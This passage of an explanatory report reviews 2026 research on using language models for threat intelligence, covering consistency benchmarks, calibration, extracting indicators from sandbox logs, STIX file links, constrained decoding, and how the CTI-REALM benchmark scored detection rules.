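A direct measure would count how often the answer to each question changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this for much easier tasks. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, has 544 simple questions in 136 families of four closely related variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The strictest score counts a family only if the model answers each of the four variants correctly in all four attempts.

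The top five of the 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. They passed every family when one success in four attempts was enough. Under the strict rule, which required consistency, they passed 85.8% of families on average (range 80.5% to 92.4%). *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score. Across all 18 models, requiring consistency instead of one success lowered scores by 7.6 to 80.1 points.

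The errors are also unevenly spread. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right in only 61% of families (0.97^16). The top five did much better than that, so their errors must cluster. If about 3% of all answers are wrong and they all fall in the 14% of families that the models failed, then roughly one answer in five is wrong within those families. The models are therefore reliable on most questions but unreliable on a few, and a user can't tell from the 97% average which kind they have asked.

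The exam's figures don't apply directly to threat reports. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, so the exam tests models' weak spots more than ordinary use would. In addition, 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception and found that extra reasoning helped far more with text and symbols. Today's best models may therefore be steadier on written reports than the 85.8% suggests, but the exam doesn't test long documents.

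*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers questions closer to ordinary reading and research. The charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of their five criteria was whether a chatbot's answer stayed materially the same over time and when they reworded the question.

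Many answers were accurate and consistent. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. Other faults recurred, such as presenting outdated figures as current or applying a rule from one part of the UK to all of it. Daily testing over ten weeks also picks up changes that are not due to chance, because companies update their chatbots and the facts themselves change. Repeating each question several times on the same day would separate random variation from these changes.

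### Can the model's confidence identify the errors?

An analyst could accept the high-confidence facts from a well-calibrated model and check the rest. The 2025 test measured calibration only for GPT-4o, because the other two models didn't supply the necessary token probabilities. GPT-4o returned its answers in named fields, one for each kind of fact. The researchers multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a field to get the confidence for that field, then calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

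| Fact | Average gap, zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking group | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Campaign | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Exploited CVEs | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Attack methods | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

A model that was 95% confident in every answer and right 67% of the time would have a gap of 0.28. Adding examples made GPT-4o more accurate on CVEs but worse calibrated, so accuracy and calibration don't necessarily improve together. The most extreme result came from the memory task, where GPT-4o after fine-tuning had an F1 of 0.00 for a group's CVEs and a gap of 0.91, meaning it was almost certain of answers that were nearly all wrong.

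The researchers also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that gave every answer 50% confidence would score 0.25. GPT-4o scored 0.32 for CVEs without examples and 0.37 with them, so an analyst would have done better to assume that every answer had a 50% chance of being right.

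Part of this may come from the way the researchers calculated confidence, because multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers lower scores. If each token has a probability of 0.98, a field of 20 tokens gets a confidence of 0.67 and one of 40 tokens gets 0.45, even if both are equally likely to be true. A field that lists six CVEs will therefore look less certain than a field with one. Token probabilities are different from the confidence that a chatbot expresses in words, which this test didn't measure.

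## Turning raw attack evidence into a valid threat-intelligence file

Raw evidence, unlike a published threat report, does not identify which traces belong to the attacker. When analysts run a suspicious program in a sandbox (an isolated computer that records what the program does), they get a log of thousands of file, registry and network events. Most of these are ordinary operating-system activity, so a model has to judge what the events mean as well as copy the right strings.

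*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, September 2026) reviewed 123 research papers on threat intelligence and found only 16 on producing or sharing it. Of the 18 practitioners the researchers surveyed, 13 had trouble with noisy logs and 3 used language models to analyse them. The researchers then tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download and run. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

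### Building evidence with known answers

Companies rarely release the evidence behind their reports, so Vasan and colleagues produced their own. They ran 49 malware samples in a security vendor's sandbox, which generated one report per sample. They also replayed five real intrusions in a network that resembled a small company's, following detailed articles from The DFIR Report, a site that documents break-ins. Each replay had 10 to 22 steps across four to eight machines, and they recorded the network traffic on every machine.

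The first labels came from the sandbox vendor's automatic annotations, the published articles and the researchers' records of what they had run. Two analysts then chose the final labels independently and settled disagreements through discussion.

The researchers used four sandbox reports and one intrusion, BlackSuit, to adjust the prompts and the scoring program. They held out the other 45 reports and four intrusions for the final test. Each model processed each input three times at a temperature of 0.7, and an item counted only if it appeared in at least two runs.

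This voting rule removes many one-off errors but also some correct answers. An error that appears in 10% of runs has a 3% chance of appearing in at least two of three runs. A correct indicator that the model finds in 40% of runs has a 35% chance of meeting that threshold (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³). The researchers excluded sandbox reports of 700 KB or more because models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the results don't cover the longest logs.

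### Finding the attacker's traces

In the 45 held-out sandbox reports, the analysts had labelled 1,472 indicators, including files, registry keys and network addresses. Vasan and colleagues compared the models with two fixed rules. One rule reported everything in the log, and the other reported only what the malware had created or modified. The recall and F1 figures here follow from their counts:

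| Method | Correct | False | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: everything recorded | 1,472 | 15,019 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Rule: created or modified | 1,472 | 2,115 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 365 | 105 | 1,107 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 363 | 145 | 1,109 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| GLM 5.2 | 461 | 451 | 1,011 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

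Claude Opus 4.8 reported 365 correct indicators and 105 incorrect ones, so its precision was 365/470 = 0.78. Its recall was 365/1,472 = 0.25, and its F1 was 2 × 0.78 × 0.25 / (0.78 + 0.25) = 0.38.

The simple "created or modified" rule has a higher F1 score than all three models. The researchers emphasise precision instead, because organisations often load shared indicators straight into blocklists. For each sandbox report, the rule lists about 80 items, of which 33 are correct, while Claude Opus 4.8 lists about 10, of which 8 are correct. The shorter list is better for automatic blocking, but an investigator who needs a complete picture of one infection might prefer the longer one.

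The low recall is also less serious for some purposes than it looks, because many of the labelled indicators are nearly identical file paths that result from one action. A model can identify the action and still miss most of its paths. More seriously, the models tended to report values that looked malicious and overlook ordinary-looking ones, such as files the malware had changed in a legitimate program's folder. A model has to trace those files to the process that changed them to recognise them as evidence.

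Because the rule missed no labelled indicator, a program could first use it to cut the 16,491 recorded artifacts to the 3,587 that the malware created or modified, and a model could then examine each one. Vasan and colleagues similarly suggest dividing a log by process or attack stage and verifying each candidate separately, but they haven't tested this.

### Deciding which techniques the evidence shows

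The models did much better when they had to name the ATT&CK techniques in the same sandbox reports. The analysts had labelled 254 techniques, not counting sub-techniques. Vasan and colleagues used Sigma detection rules as the baseline, and their counts give these results:

| Method | Correct | False | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma rules | 37 | 160 | 217 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
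| Claude Opus 4.8 | 227 | 161 | 27 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 102 | 53 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GLM 5.2 | 186 | 74 | 68 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2 had nearly equal F1 scores, but Claude Opus 4.8 missed fewer than half as many techniques as GLM 5.2 and made more than twice as many false claims.

Sigma's low score is partly due to the type of evidence. Its rules are written for Windows event logs, so the researchers had to translate the sandbox reports into that form. Almost half of the applicable rules detect suspicious program launches and commands, and malware that calls the operating system directly produces few of either. The models did not depend on one log format.

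The researchers conclude that the models had trouble deciding whether a particular report contained enough evidence of a technique, since most of their errors were not failures to remember the catalogue. When a model named the right technique, it usually got the sub-technique right too, and F1 fell only to 0.66–0.67 when the test required both. For ten techniques, every model missed the technique in some reports that showed it and claimed it in others that didn't. A model that had never learned a technique would not keep naming it. The same errors would also occur if a model knew a technique's name and definition but not the traces it leaves in a log.

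Analysts face a similar problem when they prepare a report for sharing. They have to remove details that identify the victim and keep those that identify the attacker, but a machine's name may look the same whichever side owns it. Vasan and colleagues inserted 92 identifying values, such as names and internal addresses, into the four held-out incident reports. When the prompt prioritised privacy, no model missed more than three, but GPT-5.5 also removed 50 values that identified nobody. When the prompt prioritised usefulness, GPT-5.5 missed 10 and Claude Opus 4.8 missed 8. GLM 5.2 missed three under both prompts. An organisation can also run GLM 5.2 on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send an unredacted report to an outside company.

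### Valid files with false links

For the STIX test, Vasan and colleagues gave the models written findings for the four held-out intrusions rather than raw evidence. The findings listed the software, techniques, indicators and steps of each attack, and the model had to turn each set into a STIX 2.1 file. In real use, any mistakes made in analysing the raw evidence would add to the errors made in writing the file.

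Every model produced files that stix2, the reference software library for the STIX format, could parse, and every file contained all the techniques and indicators from the findings. The models correctly classified 19 of 21 programs as either malware or a "tool", which in STIX means legitimate software that an attacker used. The distinction matters because a defender can block malware immediately, while a tool may have legitimate users on the same network.

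The links between objects were much less accurate. Some links connect a program to the technique that the attacker used it for, and others connect a file hash to the program it identifies. The findings supported 38 links in total:

| Model | Correct links | False links | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34 | 14 | 34/48 = 0.71 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 29 | 38/67 = 0.57 | 1.00 |
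| GLM 5.2 | 38 | 35 | 38/73 = 0.52 | 1.00 |

Between 29% and 48% of the links were therefore false, even though every file was valid. Some linked a hash to several programs when it belonged to only one. Four intrusions are too few to rank the models with confidence, but all three added unsupported links. Each of these errors appeared in at least two of three runs, so repeating the task and taking a majority vote would not remove them.

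*Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Generating Structured Threat Information for Autonomous Vehicle Vulnerabilities* (Erfan, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between objects and links on different data. It tested 11 open-weight models on converting 183 descriptions of vehicle-related flaws into STIX. The best F1 was 0.94 for objects but only 0.63 for links. A model can often take an object straight from the text, but for a link it must choose two objects, the relationship between them and its direction.

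Adding five similar flaws and their correct STIX files to the written instructions in the prompt raised the best F1 for links from 0.49 to 0.63. The same examples raised the best models' F1 for CWE labels to 0.99, but that score may be inflated. The software chose the examples partly by the similarity of their CWE labels, and if it used the correct label of the flaw under test to do so, the examples would have revealed that label to the models.

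Erfan and colleagues also tried dividing the work into separate steps for objects, weaknesses, techniques, links and validation. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.39 for links, compared with 0.61 in its best single-prompt run, and Codestral-22B scored 0.43, compared with 0.55. The examples in those single prompts may account for some of the difference, but the result is a reason to test the step-by-step approach that Vasan and colleagues recommend before relying on it.

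The gap between format and content also appears outside security. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from text and from transcripts of documents and meetings. GPT-5.4 followed the required format in 99.3% of cases but got every value right in only 46.9%. The scoring was strict enough to count "United States" as wrong when the expected answer was "American". The researchers work for a company whose own model was in the test, although it ranked sixth.

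### What a parser can check

Suppose an intruder used Rclone, a legitimate file-copying program, to send stolen documents to cloud storage, and used Mimikatz to steal passwords. A model writes this link:

```json
{
  "type": "relationship",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "relationship--6f1c2a54-3b7e-4d0a-9c55-1e8f0b7a2d31",
  "created": "2026-09-14T10:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-09-14T10:00:00.000Z",
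  "relationship_type": "uses",
  "source_ref": "tool--0b9d4e6c-58a1-4f3b-8e27-c4a6d1f09b72",
  "target_ref": "attack-pattern--d27a8f13-94c6-4e5b-a0f8-3c61b7e2954d"
}
```

Elsewhere in the file, the first reference belongs to Rclone and the second to OS Credential Dumping (T1003), the technique of stealing passwords from an operating system. The link is valid, but it means that the intruder used Rclone to steal passwords, which is false.

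Software could apply several increasingly demanding checks without detecting the error:

| Check | Example of an error it catches | The false Rclone link |
|---|---|---|
| JSON syntax | A missing bracket | Passes |
| Required fields and their types | No `source_ref`, or a badly written date | Passes |
| Allowed relationship names | "utilises" instead of "uses" | Passes |
| References within the file | An identifier that belongs to no object | Passes |
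| Allowed combinations of objects | A vulnerability that "uses" a tool | Passes |
| Comparison with the findings | A program linked to the wrong technique | Fails |

Not every parser makes all of these checks. The stix2 documentation lists each object's properties, their types and which ones are required. MITRE has a fixed list of relationship names for its ATT&CK data but defines the two references only as strings. MITRE's *Relationship Types* adds which kinds of object each relationship may join, including a tool that uses a technique. *STIX2.0 Draft1 Objects*, an early draft from OASIS, the standards body behind STIX, let users join any two objects under a relationship name of their own.

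The last check requires the evidence, which the parser doesn't have. Vasan and colleagues propose that each link cite the finding that supports it. An analyst could then check the Rclone link by reading one sentence instead of the whole file. The citation would need checking too, because a model could cite a real finding that doesn't support the link.

### How constrained decoding forces valid syntax

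Strong models often produce valid files from instructions alone. Developers who want a firmer guarantee can use constrained decoding, which changes how the software selects each token:

1. The developer supplies a grammar or schema that defines every acceptable output.
2. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could continue the text without breaking those rules.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
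4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they again add up to 1, and selects a token.
5. It repeats the process and allows the end marker only when the output is complete.

If *p* is a permitted token's original probability and Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens, the new probability is *p*/Z.

In an invented example, the findings describe a program that gave the intruder remote control of a computer, and the model has to fill in the program's type. The schema accepts only "malware" or "tool", and "malware" is correct. The model's probabilities for the next token are 0.36 for "malware", 0.54 for "t" and 0.10 for "backdoor".

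The software blocks "backdoor", so Z is 0.36 + 0.54 = 0.90. The probability of "malware" rises to 0.36/0.90 = 0.40 and that of "t" to 0.54/0.90 = 0.60. The software allows "t" because "tool" begins with it. After "t", the model gives "rojan" a probability of 0.90 and "ool" only 0.10. The schema doesn't allow "trojan", so "ool" is the only continuation left and its probability becomes 1.

| Complete answer | Accurate? | Valid? | Probability without the constraint | With the constraint |
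|---|---|---|---|---|
| malware | Yes | Yes | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| trojan | Yes | No | 0.486 | 0 |
| backdoor | Yes | No | 0.10 | 0 |
| tool | No | Yes | 0.054 | 0.60 |

The constraint raises the chance of an answer that is both accurate and valid from 36% to 40%. It also raises the chance of a valid but false answer from about 5% to 60%, turning many answers that a person would have understood into false ones that the software accepts.

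This happens because the software checks one token at a time and can't take into account that "t" was mostly the start of "trojan". If it compared complete answers instead, "malware" would have a probability of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.054) = 0.87. An exact comparison isn't feasible for long outputs, so researchers have developed approximations.

Commercial providers offer built-in schema modes, but these reject some schemas. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) reports 245 genuine schema rejections in tests of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on web-scraping tasks. In 132 of these cases, the schema was too large or exceeded the provider's processing limits. A schema covering a whole STIX file, with its many kinds of object, could be rejected for the same reasons.

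### Does the constraint affect accuracy?

Researchers disagree about this partly because they measure accuracy differently. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that the constraint can't reduce the probability of the correct answer if the schema permits that answer and the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same. Each step divides the answer's probability by a Z of 1 or less. In the example, the probability of "malware" rises from 0.36 to 0.40.

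The proof counts an answer as correct only if it is in the required format, so "trojan" is an error by definition. This suits a program that would reject "trojan" anyway, but not an analyst who would have read the rejected answer and corrected the format, and who now receives "tool" with no warning.

In tests on mathematics and letter puzzles, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or improved accuracy when they kept the prompt and format the same. The largest gains, of up to 17.4 percentage points, came from adding facts about the answer to the schema, such as requiring exactly four letters when a puzzle asked for the last letters of four names. Constraining the format alone may therefore help less.

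Asking for a particular format can reduce accuracy even without constrained decoding. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effects of the format request and constrained decoding separately, using mathematics, science and logic questions. Six open-weight models averaged 61.5% accuracy when they could answer freely. A prompt that requested a format such as JSON lowered this to 57.3%, and adding constrained decoding lowered it to 55.7%, so most of the loss came from the request. Constrained decoding also raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%.

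Newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy from the request. With a JSON constraint, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better than when they answered freely. But GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points under an XML constraint, because it filled the answer field with placeholder text instead of solving the problem. Lee and colleagues suggest that its training for structured output had focused on JSON. They also expect smaller effects on simple extraction than on tasks that need long reasoning, so their figures don't apply directly to threat data.

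The strongest evidence that constrained decoding can do harm comes from a small model. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 requests to schedule meetings. Every output was valid both with instructions alone and with constrained decoding, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% with instructions alone to 48.0% with constrained decoding. In one case, the model turned a 30-minute meeting into a 180-minute one, an error that a calendar would accept.

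The model was already producing valid outputs every time, so a constraint that forbade only invalid ones should have changed almost nothing. It can't explain a drop of 43.5 points. The decoder may have imposed extra rules, such as a fixed field order or particular spacing, or the two set-ups may have differed in some other way. Ray also found that another small model's accuracy changed when different software applied the same schema. The drop is a good reason to test the complete system, but it doesn't show that constrained decoding itself halves accuracy.

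Models often do better when they work out an answer before the constraint begins. Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, had models write an unrestricted draft, then produce the constrained answer with the draft in view. On school mathematics problems, the share of answers that were both valid and correct rose from 15.24% to 39.0% for a model with one billion parameters. In the malware example, a draft that concluded "this trojan is malware" would make "malware" a much more likely next token than "t". Lee and colleagues found that answering freely and reformatting afterwards significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2, using roughly twice as many tokens.

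Developers could also put more knowledge into a STIX schema, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their puzzles. Allowing only technique numbers from the current ATT&CK catalogue, and only references to objects already in the file, would prevent invented numbers and broken references. But a file with five programs and ten techniques has 50 possible "uses" links, and the schema would accept all of them, including the one from Rclone to password theft.

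## Writing detection rules and testing them on stored logs

A detection rule can be valid but wrong, like a STIX file with false links. Running the rule on the log of a recorded attack shows which malicious events it finds, which it misses and which harmless events it flags.

A syntactically valid Sigma rule can still search the wrong log, name a field that the log doesn't contain, leave out a filter or describe the behaviour too broadly. In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) therefore call valid syntax a weak proxy for a rule's quality, although their own quality scores come from an LLM judge. *RulePilot* (2025) tested generated rules more directly by running them in Splunk on logs of simulated attacks and calculating precision, recall and F1.

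### The task in CTI-REALM

*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built at Microsoft, tests agents on the whole process of turning a threat report into a detection. Agents are language models that can call software tools repeatedly and read the results before choosing the next step. The researchers carried out attacks on Linux machines, on container clusters and in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and recorded the logs. Each log covers one to three days and mixes the attack with ordinary activity.

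The agent receives a short description of the behaviour to detect. It can search 37 published threat reports, the ATT&CK catalogue, a collection of existing Sigma rules and 12 tables of log data. It then has to:

1. find a relevant threat report and explain why it is relevant
2. identify the ATT&CK techniques involved
3. find the log tables that recorded the attack
4. write queries, run them and improve them
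5. submit a final query, the rows it returned and a Sigma rule for the same behaviour.

The final query is in KQL, Microsoft's language for searching logs. The full benchmark has 50 tasks: 25 on Linux, 17 on container clusters and 8 in the cloud. In the first results, from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average reward, 0.637 out of 1. Across all 16 model configurations, the average was 0.585 on Linux and 0.282 in the cloud, where the agent had to connect several steps of an attack across different tables.

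### How the reward is calculated

The reward is a weighted average of six scores, each between 0 and 1:

reward = 0.125 × report research + 0.075 × techniques + 0.10 × tables + 0.05 × running queries + 0.50 × query F1 + 0.15 × Sigma quality

In October, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, published new results for 26 models on the same 50 tasks. The researchers work at Averlon, a security company. The open-weight model GLM-5.3-flash had the highest reward, and its stage scores reproduce the total:

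| Stage | How the benchmark scores it | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report research | LLM judges | 0.125 | 0.88 | 0.110 |
| Techniques | Comparison with the answer key | 0.075 | 0.73 | 0.055 |
| Tables | Comparison with the answer key | 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.087 |
| Running queries | Whether at least two queries returned rows | 0.050 | 0.98 | 0.049 |
| Detection query | F1 of the rows in the answer | 0.500 | 0.62 | 0.310 |
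| Sigma rule | LLM judges | 0.150 | 0.88 | 0.132 |
| Total | | 1.000 | | 0.743 |

An agent with full marks for everything except the detection query would get a reward of 0.50 on CTI-REALM without finding a single malicious event. A reward of 0.743 therefore doesn't mean that 74% of the detections worked. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* (2026) nevertheless calls its product's 72.1% on the benchmark a "success rate".

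The total can also fall when the detections have hardly changed. When Chakraborty and colleagues removed the threat reports, Claude Opus 4.6's average reward on a 25-task subset fell by 0.077. But without reports the agent automatically loses its score for report research, which had contributed about 0.10 to this model's reward. Its score for the final detection fell by only 0.01, and its scores for techniques, tables and running queries rose.

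### A rule that reads well and misses the attack

Chakraborty and colleagues print an abbreviated submission by Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to detect attackers who pipe commands into `at`, a Linux program that runs a job later. The attack included the command `echo 'command' | at now + 3 minutes`.

The Sigma rule has a fitting title, a clear description and a suitable technique number. It fires when a single log entry meets two conditions: the program is `at`, and the command line contains `| at `, `at -f` or `-c at`. This looks sensible, but on Linux the shell handles the pipe and starts `at` as a separate program. The log entry for `at` therefore doesn't contain the pipe. Three invented log entries show the effect, with the program on the left and its command line on the right:

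```
bash    bash -c "echo 'command' | at now + 3 minutes"
at      at now + 3 minutes
at      at -f backup.sh midnight
```

The first two entries come from the attack, and the third is an administrator's nightly backup. The rule misses the `bash` entry because its program is not the one the rule specifies, and misses `at now + 3 minutes` because the command line has no pipe. It flags the backup, which meets both conditions. The KQL query in the same submission finds both attack entries, but it also flags the backup because one of its alternative conditions matches every use of `at`.

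The LLM judge gave the Sigma rule 0.61, and the query's F1 was 0.35. The answer key also describes the evidence as a program called `at` with a pipe in its command line, so comparing the rule with the key might not reveal the problem, but running the rule on ordinary Linux logs would.

### What happened when the queries were run

Garg and colleagues ran each submitted query on the stored logs and compared the events it returned with those from the reference queries in the answer key. From this they calculated event precision, recall and F1 for each submission. About one in ten submissions returned counts or other summaries instead of events, so LLM judges graded those. The comparison covers only 36 of the 50 tasks, because in the other 14 at least one reference query returned nothing.

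Average event F1 ranged from 0.20 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.78 for Grok 4.6. Across the 26 models, median precision was 0.64 and median recall was 0.74. A typical model's queries therefore missed about a quarter of the reference events, and about a third of the events they returned were not in the reference set. Some of those extra events may still belong to the attack, because the reference queries can miss events too.

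Three LLM judges graded each Sigma rule against the answer key. They gave 1 for an equivalent rule, 0.5 for one that was broader or narrower, and 0 for one that was invalid or missed the behaviour. Average grades ranged from 0.32 for GPT-OSS-20B, again the lowest, to 0.91 for GPT-5.6-sol.

Event F1 measures what a query found in these logs, while the Sigma grade measures how closely the text of a rule matches the key. Fifteen models had Sigma grades between 0.85 and 0.91, but their event F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. Since the researchers did not run the Sigma rules, the difference between 0.78 and 0.91 doesn't show how much the judges overrated them. The Sigma grade is also a poor measure of how serious an error is, because a rule that is too broad gets 0.5 whether it causes two false alarms or two thousand.

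### How the original scoring misled

In its announcement of the CTI-REALM benchmark, Microsoft describes the agents' rules and queries as "validated against real attack telemetry". The agents can test their queries on the logs. The scoring program compares the rows that an agent pasted into its answer with patterns in the answer key, and never runs the agent's final query.

Suppose an attack left 20 events and a query finds only one of them. If the agent pastes that row and it matches the patterns, the original F1 is 1. But the query's recall is 1/20 = 0.05, and its true F1 is about 0.10. A good query can also score zero. One key, for theft of clipboard contents, requires the names of both the clipboard program and the shell that started it. If the agent pastes rows without the shell's name, none of them match.

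The score for techniques was meant to be a Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If the answer key contains only T1053 and an agent names T1053, T1059 and T1105, the index should be 1/3. But the scoring program only checked whether the key's numbers appeared anywhere in the agent's output. Wrong numbers didn't lower the score, so this agent would get 1. Similarly, an agent could get full marks for finding the right log tables by inspecting all 12.

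Agents are never asked for technique numbers, so the original method also scored agents too low when they recognised a technique without writing its number. Garg and colleagues instead scored the techniques tagged in the submitted Sigma rule, which raised the three GPT-5.6 models' scores by 0.23 to 0.36. Their judges could accept a tag with a different number if it described the right technique, so the new score is better evidence that a model recognised the behaviour than that it recalled the exact number.

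The original benchmark also stopped each run at 70 messages. An agent that hit the limit got zero for the whole task, even if it had already completed some stages. DeepSeek-v4-flash hit the limit on 12 of the 50 tasks. With a higher limit it finished all of them, and its average reward rose from 0.51 to 0.62. The 12 tasks could account for the whole rise if their average reward went from zero to 0.46.

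A message limit makes sense for a buyer who cares about speed, but the resulting score mixes speed with accuracy. The limit may also explain why Claude models occasionally scored zero in the original study. Chakraborty and colleagues suggested that these zeros came from riskier approaches to the hardest tasks. But an agent that finishes a task will usually get some credit for the earlier stages, so it more likely scored zero because it ran out of messages or the scoring program couldn't read its answer. Inspect Evals' *CTI-REALM*, the page for the benchmark's public code, confirms that an unreadable answer gets zero for every stage.

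The answer key also has faults. For 16 of the tables it lists, the reference query returns nothing. In nine of these, the query missed signs of the attack that Garg and colleagues' judges found. In two tasks, for example, it filtered on a username field that was empty in the attack's log entries. The judges found no sign of the attack in the other seven tables, yet the benchmark gave agents credit for inspecting them.

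Report research had a similar problem. In 18 of the 50 tasks, no report was accepted by both LLM judges as a description of the behaviour. Like the ambiguous multiple-choice question about System Information Discovery, such a task can penalise a model for not finding an answer that doesn't exist.

### How the rankings changed

These results use a limit of 300 messages, which no run reached. The reward for GPT-5.6-luna follows from its stage scores:

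| Model | Reward | F1 of pasted rows | Event F1 | Sigma grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.6-luna ranks 19th of 26 by reward but joint second by event F1, while GLM-5.3 ranks fourth by reward and joint 15th by event F1. Some of these differences may arise because the reward covers all 50 tasks and event F1 covers only 36.

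The difference in tasks can't explain all of GPT-5.6-luna's rise, however. The original method gave its queries zero on 23 tasks. At most 14 of those tasks were excluded, so at least nine were among the other 36. Its average recall on those 36 tasks was 0.83, which requires recall above zero on at least 30 of them. At least three queries that detected some of the attack must therefore have scored zero under the original method.

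The gap between the median scores of open-weight and closed models on detection queries is also wider under the new event F1 measure. Under the original method, the median F1 was 0.43 for the 19 open-weight models and 0.50 for the seven closed ones. The median event F1 scores were 0.57 and 0.71. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, scored 0.75, close to the 0.78 of the best closed model, Grok 4.6.

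The results therefore support Garg and colleagues' claim that a good open-weight model can match closed ones on this benchmark, but not the assumption that open-weight models generally do. Among the ten models with the highest rewards, price was a poor guide to performance. A full run cost $2 with GLM-5.3-flash and $50 with Claude Opus 5, yet their event F1 scores were almost equal. Each model attempted each task only once, so a difference of a few hundredths isn't enough to tell which model is better.

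### How far the LLM judges agree

Garg and colleagues had three models grade each item three times and took each model's majority verdict. The three models' verdicts agreed on 89% of technique tags, 84% of the 19 log tables they examined and 72% of Sigma rules. The rules may be harder to grade because the models must choose among three grades and work out what each rule would match. Each model gave the same grade all three times for only 73–87% of the rules.

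All three judges were also among the 26 models tested, including GLM-5.3-flash, which came first. This could bias the results, but most of GLM-5.3-flash's lead came from the score for pasted rows, which no LLM judge assigns. That score accounted for 0.020 of its roughly 0.027 lead in reward over Kimi-K3, in second place. Garg and colleagues regard the top places as shared.

Comparisons with human experts are more encouraging, at least for judging text. The benchmark's developers compared scores from the original judge, GPT-5-mini, with human ratings of 20 submissions and found a correlation of 0.87 for Sigma rules and 0.48 for report research. In *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task*, Meng, Le and colleagues (2026) asked three security experts and GPT-5.6-sol to choose the better rule in each of 270 pairs. The model agreed with individual experts in 76.7–85.9% of cases, and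 the experts agreed with one another in 81.1–85.2%.

These figures suggest that a model can stand in for an expert reader in comparing rules. But experts who only read a rule may overlook the same faults as the model, such as a pipe that never appears in the relevant log entry. Meng, Le and colleagues accept that their comparison doesn't measure how well the rules detect attacks in use.

### From stored logs to a live system

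A rule that works in a test may still fail in the system that runs it. In *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026), a program used templates, not a language model, to produce Sigma rules for detecting harmful chatbot prompts and web attacks. All 17 were valid and could be converted for two log systems. The first version of the rules for chatbot prompts caught none of 50 new harmful prompts. A revised version caught 30 in a test program but only 15 in a live log system. Maiorano attributes this drop to a compatibility layer between the rules and that system.

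Tests on small logs can also fail to reveal false alarms. Suppose a rule matches one harmless event in 100,000. It will probably cause no false alarms in a test log of 20,000 events, but a company that records ten million events a day can expect about 100 daily. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that CTI-REALM can't reproduce the volume of logs in a large organisation.

Model-generated rules can cause fewer false alarms than rules written by people. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) used real messages to compare human-written rules with those from ADÉ, an agent for detecting malicious email. ADÉ's narrower rules caught fewer known malicious messages but also flagged far fewer harmless ones. Inspect Evals' *CTI-REALM Transparency Document* recommends that organisations test every generated rule on data and have an expert review it before deploying it.

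## AI-written vulnerability reports to the curl project

Anyone can send a software project a report claiming that its code has a security flaw. A maintainer then has to spend time checking the report, even if it turns out to be wrong. A language model can write such a report in minutes, and the curl project has published an unusually full record of what happened when people began sending it AI-written reports.

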